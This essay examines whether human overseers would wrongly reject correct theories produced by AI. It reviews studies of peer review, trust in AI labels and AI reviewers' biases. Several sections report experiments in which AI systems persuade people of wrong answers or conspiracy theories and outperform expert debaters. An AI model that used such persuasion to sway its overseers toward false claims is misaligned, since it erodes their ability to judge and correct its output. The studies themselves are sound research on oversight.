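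The dispute began a few days later, when Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his doubts about the company's account. He says he first noticed the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and that he worries Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its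 biologists have no access to them.

Whether that is true matters a great deal for credit, and for whether AI agents can make such discoveries on their own. But Mestre disputes where the finding came from, not whether it is correct. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same" as his, so it was already familiar to him, though not to most biologists. If the two searches were independent, their results support each other.

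### Papers judged by the people who had asked the question

Outright rejection is better documented in AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

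| Criterion | Personas paper | Data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections, and the reviewers' circumstances could have made them resistant to unfamiliar work. They had spent months on their own answers, knew that AI agents had written the papers, and had nothing to lose by rejecting a rival approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the grades.

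Poor quality is still the better explanation. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, so they were familiar to the reviewers, who called them reasonable and interesting. Originality got the highest mark on one paper and tied for the highest on the other. The reviewers specifically criticized the agents for testing their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and giving up on them too soon. In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which does not follow. Both papers were also over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

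David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, however, called the choice of methods "bizarre", which could be how an unfamiliar approach looks to someone committed to another. But he also said that the choices seemed to have been made after the results were known, which would be a fault in any paper. An automatic reviewer that had seen only the finished papers raised many of the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the team acknowledges that it includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team has published the reviews, along with the agent's paper for the one project that is now public, so others can judge it.

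AI-written papers have occasionally done better in blind review, where referees do not know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. This doesn't show that hiding the author made the difference, because workshops have lower standards than main conferences and developers can choose which papers to submit.

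Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto made a fairer comparison in 2024 with more than 100 researchers in language processing. Some wrote research proposals, a model wrote others, and reviewers graded them without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's proposals as more novel, so the unusual content did not put them off. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers carried out a selection of the proposals. Scores then fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared, so the first reviewers had, if anything, been too generous to unfamiliar ideas.

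### The same text under different labels

An experimenter can isolate dislike of the source by giving people identical work and changing only the author's name. The best-known experiments of this kind tested ordinary readers, not specialists judging a theory or a proof.

Experiments that label text as AI-written have had mixed results. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that about 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-written, even if the headline was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans a message about public policy, telling some that AI had written it and others that a human expert had. The message changed people's views by about the same amount either way. Angelica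 Lermann Henestrosa and colleagues (2023) found that readers considered a science journalism article about as credible when told that AI had written it as when told that a person had.

Specialists could well behave differently. They have reputations to protect, and some will see AI as a rival for their jobs. They are also better able to judge the work, so an AI label should influence them less. An experiment on mathematicians would need both correct and faulty proofs. If the AI label made them reject more of both, that would indicate distrust, but if they rejected more of the faulty proofs and still accepted the correct ones, the label would only have made them more careful.

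Older research on algorithms is also mixed. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm, but that experienced forecasters discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result. This last finding is the closest in this research to Planck's complaint, though the advice was a number rather than a theory.

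Experts can also trust a machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right reading about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

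### Whether anyone has resisted a correct AI theory

None of the cases above is a documented example of specialists who understood a correct theory from an AI system and rejected it because it was unfamiliar. The grandmasters who noticed AlphaZero's move and then played something else come closest, but they passed over a chess move rather than a theory, and they were trying to learn.

The nearest historical parallel is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, which used an ordinary computer program to check well over a thousand cases. Some mathematicians disliked a proof that no person could read in full, and a few doubted it for years. Most accepted the theorem anyway, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof-checking program had verified throughout. People had disliked the method, but nearly everyone had expected the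 theorem to be true.

Most of the AI results so far, like the four-colour theorem, answer questions that people had already asked, in terms that specialists already used. The 722 manuscripts may include exceptions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model of choosing the problems itself, because some of the questions are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. But Wegener and Planck wanted colleagues to reinterpret evidence they already had, and none of the results described here requires that.

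A result announced in October may soon provide a better test. Computer scientists have long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any program can solve certain problems, and much later work depends on it. OpenAI says its model has disproved the hypothesis. According to the Hindustan Times, the company has released the model's output, so specialists can examine an argument that contradicts what most of them believed. If the disproof is correct, the dates on which they accept it and any objections they raise before then will be worth recording.

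## Whether human overseers would reject correct theories from AI

An overseer is a person or body that decides whether to accept, publish or act on what an AI system produces. Planck's complaint about physicists suggests an argument about overseers:

1. Experts resist theories that are correct but unfamiliar.
2. Overseers will be experts of this kind.
3. AI systems will produce such theories.
4. So overseers will reject some correct theories.

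Human overseers would almost certainly reject some correct theories from AI, since anyone who judges thousands of theories will make more than one mistake. But this is a weak conclusion, because a single wrongly rejected theory would make it true. The more important question is how many correct theories overseers would reject, and for how long, compared with how many wrong ones they would accept.

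### Whether experts resist ideas from AI

The histories of continental drift and quasicrystals show that experts sometimes reject a correct theory, but not how often. In both cases, most specialists changed their minds once there was good evidence.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test with AI ideas. The researchers took the research questions from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then asked the authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

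The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, while an extra point for novelty raised it by only 0.12. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to adopt the AI ideas, although both groups rated the quality of the ideas similarly.

The effect of seniority is tiny, although the finding sounds like Planck's complaint. By the published coefficient, a scientist forty years into a career would score less than 0.1 points lower than one five years in on a nine-point scale of willingness to adopt an idea. A senior scientist may also decline to adopt an idea without rejecting it, because they have plenty of other work to do.

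The preference for familiar ideas is harder to interpret because the authors had already studied these questions and often had data supporting the AI hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues adjusted for how probable the authors thought each idea was, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all of it. The study also can't show how often scientists reject correct hypotheses, because nobody knows which ones are correct.

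### Who the overseers will be

The argument works best for overseers who have built careers on the existing theory, as journal referees and grant panel members often have. But a company's employees decide which of its AI system's results to announce, and they benefit from believing those results. Managers and government officials may have no stake in any theory of the subject and know little about it. They have less reason to resist a new theory, but they are also less likely to notice its errors.

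A single theory may have to get past several of these overseers. A company could announce it in a week, a journal could refuse it for a year, and an official could act on it in the meantime.

### Whether AI will produce unfamiliar theories

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) questions whether AI can produce a conceptual revolution. It argues that current language models are very good at recombining existing knowledge and working within established frameworks. If they can do no more than that, they may produce a great many small, useful results while paradigm shifts become rarer.

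Bao and colleagues found one limitation of this kind. People seldom proposed that something has no effect, and every model tested did so even less often. A theory that replaces another has to deny something the older theory claimed, though denying that a drug has an effect is a much smaller step than denying, as Wegener did, that the continents are fixed.

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. A program turned each paper's text into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The typical diameter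 was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but this claims more than they measured. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total. Science as a whole narrows only if scientists who take up AI abandon topics that nobody else covers.

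Human overseers may have a reason to reject theories from AI, even correct ones. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't. James Evans, who worked on this study and the one about ageing scientists, has warned that AI could lead to "methodological monocultures" in which science settles too early on established paradigms, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute. However, Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also come from decades when scientists used AI to analyse measurements, so they provide little evidence about systems that propose theories.

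*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for changes in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Many long-running trends in scientific language, reasoning and collaboration continued after 2022. But Bao and colleagues found that the share of papers in medicine and social science that reported no null results, which had been falling, began to rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This could be an effect of AI, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

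None of these studies covers the mathematical results of autumn 2026. If OpenAI's model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, AI has already contradicted something most specialists believed. That would be enough to support the argument, although disproving a conjecture is a much smaller change than replacing a paradigm.

### Differences between an AI system and a young scientist

Planck's mechanism is too slow to keep up with AI. A field replaces only a few of its members each year, whereas OpenAI released 372 groups of results in a day. Overseers who reject a correct theory from AI will mostly have to change their own minds, because a new generation won't replace them in time.

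If AI produces theories faster than specialists can examine them, overseers may miss more correct theories by ignoring them than by rejecting them. In a hypothetical case where an AI system produces 1,000 theories a year and specialists can examine only 100, chosen at random, about nine in ten correct theories would go unread even if the specialists never made a mistake. Planck faced similar neglect from Clausius, who never answered his letters.

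The speed of AI systems could also help. Scientists rarely return to a theory they have rejected, but an AI system could re-examine every rejected theory whenever relevant evidence appears. Polanyi's defence of scientific authority depends on someone doing this, but he never explained who would.

An AI system also has no career in the usual sense and no reputation to lose by abandoning a theory. A field can end a dissenter's research by refusing them a post, but an AI system can continue as long as somebody pays for the computing. In biomedicine, eminent scientists seem to deter outsiders from working in their subfields, but they wouldn't deter an AI system.

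Concern for their reputations makes scientists stubborn, but it also makes them careful, since a false claim can ruin a career. An AI system loses nothing by proposing hundreds of wrong theories. The company behind it does have a reputation and money at stake, so overseers have reason to doubt what it chooses to announce.

Overseers can ask an AI system for evidence, and this is the difference that most favours new theories. The system can write a proof for a computer to check, derive a prediction or design an experiment. Geologists accepted continental drift after predictions about magnetic stripes on the seafloor came true, but nobody could have measured those stripes for Wegener in 1926.

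Outside mathematics, though, someone still has to run the test. An AI system might design a trial of a theory of human ageing in an afternoon, but the trial could take thirty years. A theory that mainly reinterprets old evidence, as Planck's did in the 1890s, may offer nothing new to test at first. An overseer would then have to rely on argument, and AI can produce a great many arguments for false theories as well as true ones.

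### Persuasive falsehoods

Overseers may therefore accept too much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, the AI systems still beat them by 4.1 points.

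The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

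In this study, experts tried to persuade online survey participants about policy, not specialists about a theory in their own field. Specialists may be harder to persuade, and AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring if a field will argue about a theory for years, but less so if an overseer has to approve a treatment the same week.

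Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 questions that had correct answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI system. The researchers instructed some advisers always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one.

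| | Always-right AI persuaded people | Always-wrong AI persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% of the time | 21% of the time |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% of the time | 48% of the time |

In a study by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback did not learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. Participants' trust began high and fell only when they saw mistakes, which is the reverse of what Planck described. But the researchers chose questions so hard that undergraduates who tried them beforehand got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to resist. A specialist would normally know more, but perhaps not about a truly new theory. Overseers also couldn't get feedback on a question that science hasn't settled, because nobody could give them the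 correct answer.

Telling an AI to use only accurate arguments can weaken its case for false theories more than its case against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, a model that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. Another model, told to use only accurate arguments, raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 11 when it argued against it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims also lowered belief to below its starting level. The 4.6-point rise is a warning to overseers because it suggests that a model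 can make a false theory more believable using mostly accurate facts.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

An invented example shows how the risk of rejecting correct theories is connected to the risk of accepting wrong ones. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 theories, of which 50 are correct. Overseers accept 60 per cent of the correct theories and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Policy | Correct theories accepted, of 50 | Wrong theories accepted, of 950 | Share of accepted theories that are correct |
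|---|---|---|---|
| Present overseers (60% and 10%) | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| More open overseers (90% and 30%) | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Better tests (95% and 1%) | about 48 | about 10 | 83% |
| More open overseers, then better tests | about 43 | about 3 | 94% |

The present overseers reject 20 correct theories, so a later historian would have many mistaken rejections to cite. But more than three-quarters of the theories they accept are wrong. If they become more open, they accept 15 more correct theories and 190 more wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a correct theory does more than about 13 times as much good as accepting a wrong one does harm. Persuasion that works equally well for true and false theories would have much the same effect as openness.

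Better tests reduce both kinds of mistake. This agrees with Akerlof and Michaillat's model, in which slightly stronger tests could save a correct theory from biased judges. Openness is still useful as a first step. If open-minded overseers choose which theories to test, they need to test only 330 of the 1,000 to find about 43 correct ones, provided the tests don't tend to misjudge the same theories as the overseers.

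The best policy also depends on how often the AI systems are right. If 500 of the 1,000 theories were correct, the present overseers would reject 200 correct theories and accept only 50 wrong ones. If they became more open, they would accept 150 more correct theories and 100 more wrong ones. Suspicion that makes sense towards today's AI systems could therefore do harm if it persisted when later systems were right much more often. Overseers would need to keep measuring how often the theories turn out to be correct, including a sample of those they rejected.

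### Whether AI reviewers would be more open

Specialists can't read everything, so they may hand some of the reviewing to other AI systems. In *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, Rodríguez de la Vega (2026) hopes that AI could make peer review less of a gatekeeper and more open to risky, unconventional research. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews.

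Baumann and colleagues studied papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with people's scores. Agreement among reviewers is bad for unfamiliar work, because a strange but correct paper may need only one reviewer to champion it. If each of three reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of seeing its merit and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If they always agree, the chance is 30 per cent.

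The AI reviewers also raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points when a language model rewrote the papers without adding any science. Baumann and colleagues report that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this is weaker evidence, since a committee's decision doesn't show whether a paper was right.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested more directly whether AI reviewers are conservative. They had nine language models review papers that already had a citation record. Human reviewers gave slightly lower scores to papers that later rated as more disruptive on the disruption index, with a correlation of −0.09, and for one of the models the correlation was −0.21. That model's scores also predicted citations after five years a little better than the human scores did, though its training data may have included information about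 which papers became famous. On this evidence, AI reviewers are somewhat more conservative than people. But a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and the disruption index is a doubtful measure of new ideas.

Other tests found AI reviewers too generous. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) reports a "yes-bias". In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions from real papers. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) instead found a bias towards cautious verdicts of "medium novelty", even when a model's own reasoning supported a different verdict.

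These results are more compatible than they look. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges' ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper seven out of ten overrates bad papers and underrates exceptional ones. Akella and colleagues clearly saw the overrating of bad papers. Their models' scores typically differed from people's by about five points out of ten on the papers that people rated worst, but by no more than about one point on the papers that people rated best.

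Training can make AI reviewers stricter without making them more open. *NovBench* (2026) compared a general model with one trained on past peer reviews. The general model was too favourable, while the specialised one was more critical, sometimes excessively, and could invent faults. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings, and it could predict which of two ideas a biologist would rate as more novel 69 per cent of the time. Two human conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61 per cent of the time. But a model trained in the same way on the opinions of American geologists in 1930 would have learned to reject continental drift. Bao and colleagues think a model can learn scientists' current taste, but that reproducing how scientific communities change their taste is harder.

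AI reviewers also respond to signs of confidence and status. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models gave lower scores to papers after a rewrite made them sound less confident. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that AI reviewers penalise cautious writing and favour prestigious institutions. Such reviewers might have given Arthur Holmes a low score because he presented his convection currents as speculation.

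A false claim may be more persuasive when it looks scholarly. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave AI research agents misleading sources. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion 61 per cent of the time when the source looked like a scientific paper and 37.5 per cent of the time when it looked like an online post.

A more informative test would give AI reviewers theories that experts once wrongly rejected. Current models have learned from modern textbooks that the continents move, so a fair test would use a model trained only on text from before 1931. Researchers could ask it to judge both Holmes's 1931 paper and the sunken isthmuses that Schuchert and Willis proposed soon afterwards. If the model rated Holmes's theory higher than American geologists did, and the isthmuses lower, that would be some evidence that AI reviewers can avoid the mistakes of the experts whose work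 they learned from.
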